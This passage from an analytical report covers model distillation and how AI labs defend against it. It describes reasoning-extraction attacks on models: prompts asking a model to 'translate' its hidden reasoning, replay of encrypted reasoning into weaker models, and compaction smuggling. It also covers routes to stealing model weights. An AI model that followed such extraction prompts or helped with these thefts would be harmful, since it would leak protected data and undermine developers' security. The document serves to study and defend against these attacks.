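Network records can connect accounts that have nothing else in common. While looking into biological research, Anthropic found a new account with a randomly generated email address that operated through anonymising infrastructure in the United States. Its operator had logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

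In that case the network evidence led to the reseller but didn't show who its customers were. Distillation investigations face the same problem when several labs share a reseller's accounts. To name a lab, Anthropic needs further evidence, such as request metadata that matches particular employees.

### What happens after a ban

Bans have so far mostly interrupted campaigns without ending them. Alibaba had a second pool of accounts, so banning its first pool of nearly 5,000 did not cut it off. Just Security reports that in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

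Resellers plan for bans. CNAS found that one relay service, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary operating expenses. Suppose an account costs $10 to set up. If the lab bans it after 1,000 requests, the reseller has to add one cent to the price of each request to recover the money, or ten cents if the ban comes after 100 requests. Faster bans can therefore make extraction more expensive even if the reseller never runs out of accounts.

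If a lab bans the first few accounts it finds, the operator learns that something gave them away and can change the rest before investigators have linked them. If the lab waits, it may be able to remove a whole pool together, but the distiller keeps collecting answers. At Alibaba's peak, one day's delay would have given the company nearly 3 million more exchanges.

Anthropic eventually recognised the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba, but it failed to prevent them. It had told American lawmakers about Alibaba's campaign in June, and its later count runs through July.

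### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose

In the July campaign, the number of suspicious users OpenAI saw almost quadrupled in about three days before the company stopped the operation. Johnson reports that OpenAI banned accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, separates protecting individual requests and responses from investigating coordinated campaigns. It also treats resistance to reasoning extraction and success against campaigns as things to be measured separately. The distinction is useful because a model might never reveal its private reasoning and still give useful answers to 10,000 fraudulent accounts.

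Google has disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Unlike the other two companies, it didn't name those responsible. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google pointed more generally to companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge.

Anthropic has published the most about how it detects distillation and whom it suspects. Its defences are therefore easier to describe, but not necessarily more effective. Another lab might publish less because its detection is weaker and finds fewer campaigns, or because its detection is excellent and it doesn't want to help distillers. A fair comparison would require each lab's false alarm rate and an estimate of the traffic it misses, perhaps from testers who imitate a distiller with the lab's permission.

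### Traffic that a lab cannot see properly

The detection methods above assume that the lab can see who is asking. This often isn't true when customers buy access through another company.

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, for instance, the request goes to Amazon. Amazon can see all four kinds of signal, while Anthropic may see few or none. CNAS quotes Amazon's promise that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Companies with confidential data value this promise, but it prevents the model developers, who know most about distillation, from looking for it. The cloud company could look, but it has less reason to, since it earns money from many developers' models and doesn't depend on any one of them staying ahead. CNAS adds that the relevant evidence may be scattered across the cloud company's security, safety and sales teams.

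Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request as it passes through, but investigators can't search past conversations for a pattern that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic lists abuse of these arrangements among the ways that state-linked biology researchers evade its controls. It doesn't say that the distillation campaigns used them, though they would limit investigations of distillation in the same way.

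Routing services such as OpenRouter can make distillers harder to identify. They can send requests under their own credentials and from their own network, so a distiller's traffic looks like that of any other customer of the service. The service holds the records that would identify the distiller, but has no obligation to share them. OpenRouter offers a setting that restricts requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but customers have to turn it on, so it helps only those who already want to follow the rules.

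A distiller can also run open-source routing software, such as LiteLLM, on its own computers, which leaves no outside company with records to share. CNAS argues that governments can't regulate this at the software level, because anyone can set up another copy.

Transfer stations mix extraction with everyday requests, so an account can look normal overall even if a tenth of its traffic comes from a distiller. The lab can still examine the prompts, but it has to separate the suspicious ones from the rest.

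Purchased logs are the hardest case. A lab may detect the reseller that recorded the conversations, but it can't see the later sale. Banning the reseller's accounts stops it from collecting new conversations through those accounts, but its customers keep the logs they have already bought.

### Sharing evidence between competitors

A distiller that spreads its requests across several providers may not look suspicious to any one of them. If the providers compared records, they might find the same payment details or prompt template on more than one service.

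OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported the arrangement in April, citing people familiar with it. OpenAI later shared information about the July campaign with the forum and warned that other companies' models had the same flaw.

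The forum gives competing labs a mechanism for the cooperation the government wants, although SecureWorld says they have no established one. But xAI wasn't a member when CNAS published its paper in June, and CNAS wanted American routing services to take part as well. As SecureWorld points out, the advisory also doesn't specify who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

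CNAS identifies two legal worries that slow the companies down. The first is antitrust law, which makes competitors cautious about exchanging information. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and doesn't reveal things like prices. Congress added a legal exemption the following year. But distillers misuse a commercial service without necessarily using malware or breaking into a network, so the existing rules don't clearly cover sharing information about them.

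The second is the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that restricts what providers can disclose about customers' messages and records. The law has an exception for protecting the provider's rights or property, but it is unsettled whether that exception allows companies to share signals routinely across an industry. CNAS wants the two agencies to confirm that companies may exchange account indicators, network origins and behavioural patterns, as long as they leave out the content of prompts and the personal details of legitimate users.

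Companies could still compare prompts by exchanging hashes, short codes computed from a text that don't reveal the text. Technology companies already use a similar system to find copies of terrorist videos and images. Two labs that found the same hash would know they had received the same prompt. But changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash, and distillers already use many variations of the same prompt. The labs would need hashes that stay similar when the texts are similar, or would have to remove the parts that vary before computing the hash.

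The government could also give labs evidence that no company has. CNAS suggests that the NSA tell labs who is behind particular accounts and how reseller networks are organized. Few people at AI companies have the security clearances to receive classified intelligence, so much of this would have to be shared in unclassified form. Smaller AI developers need help too, but public advice on how to detect distillers would also show distillers what to avoid.

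### What detection costs honest customers

The 9,990 honest accounts in the earlier example would include some of a lab's best customers, such as large teams that share accounts, run automated jobs overnight and adopt new models on the day of release. Paganini expects companies whose employees share AI accounts to face closer monitoring. Researchers who test models are also easy to mistake for distillers because they send thousands of similar questions and save the answers.

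A wrongly banned business may lose a tool that its products depend on. A ban can also hit a customer whose API key was stolen, since some resellers use stolen keys. If the lab recognises the theft, it can reduce that harm by cancelling the key and leaving the customer's account open.

These defenses also burden people who never trigger an alert. Regional blocks shut out ordinary users in China along with the labs there. Stricter checks on educational and startup accounts mean more work for students and small companies. Keeping prompts for longer would help investigators, but customers would have to trust the provider with more of their private data.

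The agencies also want labs to give suspected distillers less useful answers without telling them. SecureWorld notes that any heavy user might now wonder whether this has happened to them. Customers who get slightly worse answers may conclude that the model isn't very good, and not know to appeal as they would if their account were closed.

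## How labs make answers harder to learn from

Some distillers will always get past account checks, so labs also try to make the answers less useful for training. They can hide the most instructive part of an answer, degrade it, or leave a mark in it that shows up in the student model.

### Hidden and summarized reasoning

The reasoning trace is usually the most instructive part of an answer. OpenAI's customers see only a summary of it, and Anthropic says that Claude now summarizes its internal reasoning too. Suppose a model finds a bug after ruling out three wrong theories about the cause. The full trace shows how the model tested each theory, while the summary might mention only that it considered several causes before finding a faulty date conversion. The customer gets the same repaired program either way, but a student model trained on the summary doesn't see how to rule out the wrong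 theories.

Both companies have trained students to measure the difference. One that Anthropic trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. These figures come from 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. How much protection the summaries offer depends on the student's score before distillation. They would still provide more than half of the gain from full traces if the student started at 60%, but only about a sixth if it started at 70%.

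The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a similar experiment by OpenAI. The teacher was a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, and it worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries and another on the full reasoning, then gave both a little reinforcement learning. The table shows how the two copies scored on two tests of cyber skills when allowed the most reasoning.

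| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full reasoning instead of summaries helped in every row, but reinforcement learning helped more. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full reasoning had scored before it. A distiller with enough chips can therefore make up for much of what the summaries leave out, though it would still be eight to ten points behind on these tests.

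With a much smaller allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed. The student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%, perhaps because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning limits how much capability a copier gets, and plans to test other students and training methods.

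Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest customers. In a developer's note, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous agent did. The trace isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and may allow someone to stop the agent before it does damage. A summary could easily leave out the step that revealed the problem.

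Customers can still ask for a hidden trace. Anthropic found one distiller telling Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages. OpenAI now uses attacks that worked in the past to train its models to refuse such requests, and it runs classifiers on both the requests and the answers. The classifiers also check the values a model sends to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

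### Encrypted reasoning and the replay flaw

Hidden reasoning creates a problem for coding agents. An agent may call a model hundreds of times during one job, and the model works better if it can use its earlier reasoning. The lab could keep that reasoning on its own servers, but some customers don't want the lab to store their data.

Becker (2026) explains in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* that OpenAI's API encrypts the reasoning trace and gives it to the customer's software as an unreadable string. The software sends the string back with the next request, and OpenAI's server decrypts it for the model. Anthropic calls its version a "thinking signature" and describes it as a reference that its API uses to look up the raw trace.

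The customer never holds the key, but the model reads the decrypted text and can repeat it. Customers could also take a string from one conversation and use it in another. The cryptographer Matthew Green became interested in the strings after he hit a strange error while trying to connect an AI agent to Claude. In Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, he wrote that his weekend project mostly didn't expose "a particularly exciting vulnerability".

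By August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues had built on Green's work to extract reasoning from the models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The security company Snyk describes the attack on its page about the research, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. An attacker could replay a strong model's encrypted reasoning into a weaker model from the same company and get that model to reveal it. The weaker model only has to copy text, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. A lab's best reasoning was therefore only as safe as the weakest model that could read it. According to Becker, OpenAI's models were the hardest of the three to attack, partly because only other GPT-5.6 models could read GPT-5.6 reasoning.

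Distillers were already exploiting the same weakness. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got Claude to turn saved thinking signatures back into full reasoning. The July campaign against OpenAI used much the same method, and OpenAI says the operators "did not break our encryption". OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts over two days, but these were attempts, so the number of reasoning traces extracted could be much smaller.

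### How well the fixes held

By August, the companies' first fixes had stopped the published attack. That month, researchers at Xint, a company that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, discovered a way around OpenAI's fix. OpenAI had stopped models from directly reading a trace that a different model wrote. But its API offers compaction, in which a model shrinks a long conversation into an encrypted item. The model that wrote the reasoning could put it into the compacted item, and older models could still read and repeat the item's contents.

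Becker, who works at Xint, says this worked at every level of reasoning effort the team tried. According to Johnson, OpenAI had already said in its September announcement about the July campaign that it had fixed a bug that let users decrypt one conversation's data in another. It fixed this second problem on 23 October, more than three weeks after announcing the first fix, and paid the researchers $6,000.

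Both companies have since restricted changes to the conversation around the reasoning. Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking" with Claude Fable 5.1, which stops new API accounts from changing the messages, tools or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that come before Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says attackers commonly edit these to make Claude reveal that reasoning. This applies to accounts created after 31 August 2026, according to 许. Older Claude models also can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produces for it.

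The cut-off date spares existing customers from rebuilding their software at once, but it also exempts anyone who has stolen the key to an older account, such as one opened in July. Older accounts should therefore be worth more to resellers than new ones.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models also tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it. This can hurt developers who aren't distilling the model. An agent that has read 40 files may shorten the earliest ones to save money and lose the reasoning that followed. The model then has to think again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, or shortening it with OpenAI's own compaction feature, which keeps the reasoning but is also the feature Xint had used to extract it.

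OpenAI tested these defences with six AI attackers that changed their methods as they went. The attackers saw only what an outside customer could see. 日本時事新聞 reports their average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, defences at launch | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

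In the first column, more than half of the attacks on GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning still worked, even though the model came out in September, after OpenAI's first round of fixes.

The drop from 54.0% to 0.2% is a factor of 270, but an attacker can choose what to attack. The success rate of its best option fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, so a factor of 60 is a fairer measure of the improvement. Some of that improvement may be due to differences between the models rather than the defences. OpenAI's attackers may also be less inventive than a lab with thousands of accounts, so testing with attackers from outside the company would be better.

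Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence from real traffic suggesting that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". That count can include only extraction that Anthropic recognises, so a method it has missed would make the defences look better than they are. It also covers only Anthropic's own infrastructure, not customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud platforms.

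Losing 99% of its exchanges could still leave a lab with enough to train on. A campaign as big as Alibaba's, which had 151 million exchanges, would have about 1.5 million left, nearly twice as many as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. This comparison overstates how much useful data would remain, because not all of Alibaba's exchanges contained usable reasoning.

### What blocked requests cost

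Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and says fewer than 0.1% of honest requests trigger it. OpenAI gave no comparable figure in its November account of its defences, according to 日本時事新聞.

Even such a low rate can disrupt long agent jobs. If a job takes 1,000 requests and the classifier wrongly blocks one in 1,000 at random, the chance of at least one interruption is about 63%. In practice, the mistakes probably affect certain customers more, such as developers who ask a model to explain its earlier decisions while debugging their agent.

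Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that legitimate customers can be charged for a blocked request even though the model never answers it. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's error rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes sense because distillers could otherwise test thousands of methods for almost nothing, but it takes money from people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic also sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning.

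Anthropic says it has also lost meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. Distillers are paying customers until the lab bans them, so a lab under commercial pressure has a reason not to search thoroughly for them.

### Altering answers for suspected distillers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise labs to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. A lab could remove the useful explanations from an answer, switch the account to a weaker model, or introduce mistakes.

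A distiller that is banned knows it needs new accounts, but one that receives altered answers might keep paying for bad data. This works only if the distiller doesn't notice the changes, and the agencies say some Chinese companies already have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting countermeasures.

A distiller could check for spoiled answers by mixing in problems that it knows the teacher normally solves. If the lab spoils one answer in 20 at random, 100 such problems have a 99.4% chance of including at least one spoiled answer. Spoiling one in 1,000 would escape the same check about 90% of the time, but would barely damage the training data. The distiller can also run the tests on every program it collects and throw away those that fail, as a careful lab would do anyway.

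Wrongly suspecting a customer does more harm here than with a ban. In the earlier example of a fairly good detector, about 11 out of 12 flagged accounts belonged to honest customers. If the lab secretly gave those customers worse code, some would put it into their products. Researchers who send thousands of test questions could publish benchmark scores for a model that no ordinary customer uses.

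Even an account correctly flagged for distillation can carry requests from honest people, who would see an altered answer before any model was trained on it. A lab that alters answers should at least avoid adding errors, and only remove explanations or make the reasoning less instructive.

### Choosing words that teach badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) proposes a way to make a teacher model's answers harder to learn from as it generates them. The teacher normally picks each token according to its own probabilities. Antidistillation sampling adjusts those probabilities to favor tokens that would make a student trained on them perform worse.

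As before, *p*(*w*) and *q*(*w*) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for a token *w*. Here *L* is the student's loss on the skill the lab wants to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems. Training on *w* moves the student's weights in the direction that makes *w* more likely, which is the gradient ∇log *q*(*w*). The resulting change in *L* is roughly proportional to

Δ(*w*) = ∇*L* · ∇log *q*(*w*).

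A positive Δ(*w*) means that learning to write *w* would increase the student's loss, so it would get worse at the mathematics problems. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

*p*(*w*) × exp(λ Δ(*w*)).

The number λ sets how strongly the teacher favours harmful tokens. At zero, it samples normally.

The lab doesn't have the distiller's student, so it estimates Δ with a proxy, a small model of its own. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so the lab moves a copy of the proxy's weights slightly in the direction that increases *L* and compares the two versions' log probabilities for each token. A token gets a positive score if the altered copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. The lab has to run the proxy alongside the teacher for every token generated, which adds to the cost of each answer.

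A larger λ harms the student more but moves the text further from what the teacher would have written. In the sentence about pouring coffee, the teacher gave "cup" a probability of 0.7, "mug" 0.2 and "sink" 0.1. Suppose their harm scores are −1, +1 and 0. With λ at 0.5, the probability of "cup" falls to about 0.50 and that of "mug" rises to 0.39, and most readers wouldn't notice anything odd. With λ at 2, the teacher writes "mug" 88% of the time. In a long reasoning trace, changes like this could lead the teacher itself to a wrong answer.

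The protection also depends on the proxy resembling the real student. A token that makes the proxy learn the wrong thing may have little effect on a much larger model with different training. A distiller would also remove some of the protective wording if it kept only traces with correct answers and had its own model rewrite them.

### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

A lab can avoid damaging the teacher's reasoning by changing the trace after the teacher has finished. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote traces using either optimised instructions or gradient-based methods. They aimed to make the traces less useful for training other models, or to hide a watermark in them, without making the teacher less accurate.

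Rewriting a trace differs from summarizing it mainly in its goal. A summary is shorter and leaves things out, while a rewritten trace could be as long as the original and still read well to a customer. The rewrite might therefore preserve more of the traceability O'Shei wants. But a customer investigating a failure with the trace needs to know what the model actually considered, and a fluent rewrite could mislead them more than an obvious summary.

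Rewriting also leaves the original trace intact. If the lab sends that trace back encrypted for the next step of a conversation, a replay attack would recover it and make the rewriting useless. Antidistillation sampling protects better against this attack because the original trace already contains the unhelpful tokens.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Watermarks give a lab evidence that a student model learned from its answers, which is otherwise hard to show, but they don't stop anyone from training on those answers.

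In one common watermark design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than in ordinary text, where they make up about 50% of the words. A student model trained on a lot of watermarked text may pick up some of the same preference.

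Suppose the student uses favoured words 51% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, the share varies by about 0.5 percentage points by chance, so 51% would be weak evidence. With 100,000 tokens, it varies by only about 0.16 points. The one-point excess is more than six times that, and chance would produce such a result less than once in a billion tries. Many Chinese models have open weights, so an American lab could generate as much text from them as it needed.

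Even a strong statistical result wouldn't rule out that the student model had picked up the pattern from AI-written text on the web. A lab could get better evidence by using a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts. If a student showed one group's pattern, it probably didn't come from ordinary web text. The lab might also learn which reseller's logs the student's developer had bought.

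A distiller can weaken a watermark by having another model rephrase the answers before training. But if Claude's text carried a watermark, cleaning Claude's outputs with Claude, as Zhipu allegedly did, would add a new one. Later reinforcement learning could also remove a slight preference for certain words.

A fingerprint is a more specific mark, such as an unusual answer to a particular question. Mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps for the same purpose, since a rival's map that showed one was very likely a copy. A lab could plant a harmless oddity in answers to suspicious accounts and later check whether a new model reproduces it. One planted detail is easier for a distiller to filter out than a statistical pattern spread over millions of words, but it would be easier to explain to a court or a journalist. The lab also has to put something false or strange into an answer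 that an honest customer might receive.

### Useful answers are also training data

A customer who pays for a working program has to receive it, and a distiller can save the same file. A lab can therefore remove only what its customers will do without. Reasoning traces are the best candidate for removal because many customers want only the result, so labs have focused most of their effort on them.

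Summaries remove information, as long as the full trace stays secret. If a summary omits a failed approach, nobody can recover it from the summary with certainty. A distiller can have another model invent plausible reasoning that leads to the same answer, but the result depends on that model's ability as well as the teacher's. Encryption and preserved thinking help keep the removed information secret, but a single flaw can expose all of it.

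Classifiers, usage limits and charges for blocked requests mostly make copying more expensive. If each attempt to extract a trace costs five cents and 54.0% of attempts succeed, as they did against the earlier defences, 800,000 traces would cost about $74,000. At a 0.9% success rate, they would cost about $4.4 million, which Alibaba could afford but a small lab might not.

A distiller wouldn't have to pay that average for long, though. At five cents each, the 12,000 test requests that one lab sent to Claude would cost about $600. The few methods that worked could then supply traces for a few cents each until Anthropic noticed. The price depends as much on how quickly the lab under attack blocks a working method as on how many methods fail. Anthropic says it has banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack.

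Antidistillation sampling and harmful rewriting fall between these groups. They can hide or distort what the student would have learned, but a distiller may be able to repair the damage with filtering and its own reinforcement learning. Watermarks leave all the information in place, so they deter distillation only if being caught has consequences.

These defenses do little to prevent other uses of a teacher model. A distiller who asks Claude to grade a student model's answer mainly needs the grade, and Hong and colleagues got good results from a text-only judge without its private reasoning. Grades are hard to protect because ordinary users need them too, such as a programmer who asks whether some code is correct. Tasks with automatic tests are just as hard to protect, because a test that works for a customer also works as a training environment.

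Agents reveal more about how a model solves a problem than chatbots do. To fix a program on a customer's computer, a model has to choose which files to open, run commands, read the errors and try again. The customer's software carries out these steps, so it can record them in order even if the lab hides the reasoning between them. As more customers use models this way, hiding the reasoning will protect a smaller share of what a student model could learn. To hide the steps too, a lab would have to run the whole job on its own machines and return only the finished work, which many customers wouldn't accept, or not sell the model at all.

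## What stealing weights or secrets takes, and the cases on record

Nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, but a thief could still copy its weights or find out how the developer made it. The most detailed public study of how someone might steal the weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and lists 38 methods a thief could use. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets, though mostly outside AI.

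### Ways in

An intruder who comes in over the network usually starts by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into giving up a password. They take over an ordinary computer, then work towards systems with more access until they reach the weights. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. Installing every update isn't enough to keep governments out, because they also collect zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

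Insiders start much closer to the weights than outside attackers do. A foreign government could bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. If each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, a lab with 1,000 such people has about a 9.5% chance of a theft that year, and a lab with 30 has about a 0.3% chance. The real reduction in risk would be smaller, because a spy agency would concentrate on those 30.

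A lab also depends on companies whose security it doesn't control. It rents computers, buys chips and builds on other people's code. A thief could tamper with any of these, or steal from a contractor that already has access to the lab's systems.

Someone with physical access may not need much skill. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Its list of attacks goes as far as armed break-ins and military takeovers. It also includes distillation, because the study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it.

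Good protection against one method of theft doesn't make up for weakness against another. A lab with excellent network security could still have its weights stolen from a forgotten backup.

### Five levels of security

RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and described the level of security a lab would probably need against each. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

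| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, an insider threat programme |
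| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, secure hardware from extremely reliable suppliers |

SL2 provides no protection against insiders. At SL4, the lab stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. Many of the experts independently recommended this technology, but it wasn't ready for production use in 2024.

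The higher levels also rely on independent layers of protection: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently stopped 90% of attackers, one in 100 would get through two layers, one in 10,000 through four and one in 100 million through eight. Real layers are rarely that independent, because a single administrator's account may give access through several of them.

In 2024 RAND said that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lowest two levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement, and a lab that does everything listed under SL4 hasn't proved that it can keep out a state.

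### What labs say about their own security

When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was unusually clear about which attackers the new standard covered. It said the standard should protect the weights from most attackers, including organised criminals, but excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. That is roughly SL3 without protection against the most dangerous insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used the levels as goals for models with certain dangerous abilities, which doesn't mean the company had reached them. Neither company claimed that it could withstand a determined state.

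In July 2026, RAND wrote that the lower-level measures were close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them. Outsiders can't easily be more definite, because a lab that published the details of its defences would help attackers. The public mostly has to rely on broad statements from companies, which have a reason to sound secure. An audit by someone with access to the systems would be better evidence.

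### How long it takes to move a terabyte

Weights are harder to steal than most secrets because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in about 2.2 hours. If the lab let only one gigabyte a day leave the system that holds the weights, the transfer would take 1,000 days.

A thief could compress the weights first, as Brown and colleagues warn in their paper on weight theft. The table is based on the assumption that the thief can make the file ten times smaller. Compressing it that heavily would probably make the model somewhat worse.

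| Limit on outgoing data | Full file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 100 days |

A slow transfer gives the lab more time to notice. If the lab has a 1% chance each day of detecting it, a thief who needs ten days succeeds about 90% of the time, one who needs 100 days about 37% of the time, and one who needs 1,000 days almost never. The model also loses value during the transfer. It would be nearly three years old after 1,000 days, but after 100 days it could still be better than anything the thief already had. The best Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months.

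The experts argued heatedly about whether a lab can limit outgoing data without harming its business. Much depends on where the limit applies. A token of text takes about four bytes, so a limit of one gigabyte a day allows roughly 250 million tokens. A lab that sells a trillion tokens a day sends out four terabytes of text, four times the size of the model in this example, so it couldn't apply the limit to its whole service.

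The lab could apply the limit to each group of machines that holds a copy of the model. With 10,000 groups, each would send out only 0.4 gigabytes of text a day. But a thief who controlled 100 of these groups could take a different part of the model from each and finish in ten days. The lab would also have to enforce the limit in hardware, as SL4 requires, because an intruder who took over the machines could switch off a software limit.

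In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced early limits on outgoing bandwidth for this reason. These limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The higher security levels therefore ban devices near the weights, and SL5 also requires supervision of everyone who goes in.

### What a thief would still need

According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers that the weights belong to) to use them. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because it is much smaller and more employees need to know it. A thief might also be able to work it out from the weights.

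Running a model costs far less than training one. The study estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. For that amount, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens. These 2024 figures assume the thief can get chips at ordinary prices.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, a one-terabyte model needs at least ten, plus some extra memory for the conversations in progress. That might be enough for a small group of analysts or hackers. Serving millions of customers could take many thousands of chips, and so could training the stolen model further with large-scale reinforcement learning. A chip shortage would therefore hinder a company that wanted to sell the model much more than an intelligence agency that wanted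 to use it in secret.

The thief also needs serving software, which splits the model across the chips and coordinates their work. Open-source programs do this for open-weight models, but they may not work with a lab's private design, particularly if the lab built it for custom hardware such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A good engineering team could probably write the missing software, but the stolen model would become more outdated in the meantime.

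Know-how is harder to replace. The weights contain what the model learned, but not the data, failed experiments or training methods behind it. A thief could adapt the stolen model to other tasks, but to match the lab's next model, they would have to steal again or work out how to build it themselves.

### Why secrets are harder to guard

A thief who wants to build the next model needs the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithmic insights. A lab can keep weights on a few servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation.

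Limits on outgoing data don't protect secrets this small. Even with a limit of one gigabyte a day, a kilobyte of code gets out in less than a tenth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such secrets and adapt the five levels of weight security to protecting them. Their main recommendation is compartmentalization, in which each employee learns only what their work requires, so a single spy or stolen laptop exposes less.

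This slows research, because someone stuck on a training problem may not be allowed to know that a colleague in another group has already solved it. At the two highest levels, the lab might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work. Some of these measures could take years to prepare and might need government support. A lab would also find them hard to impose on researchers who could get a job elsewhere, so secrets seem likely to stay less secure than weights.

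### The cases on record

The best-known cases differ widely in what the lab lost and how strong the evidence is. Only two involved the weights of a leading model.

| Target and date | Loss | Who did it | For whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and software | Linwei Ding, an engineer | His own company and another in China | Jury verdict, now under appeal |
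| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of its technology from staff discussions | Unidentified hacker | No known state | Press report citing unnamed people |
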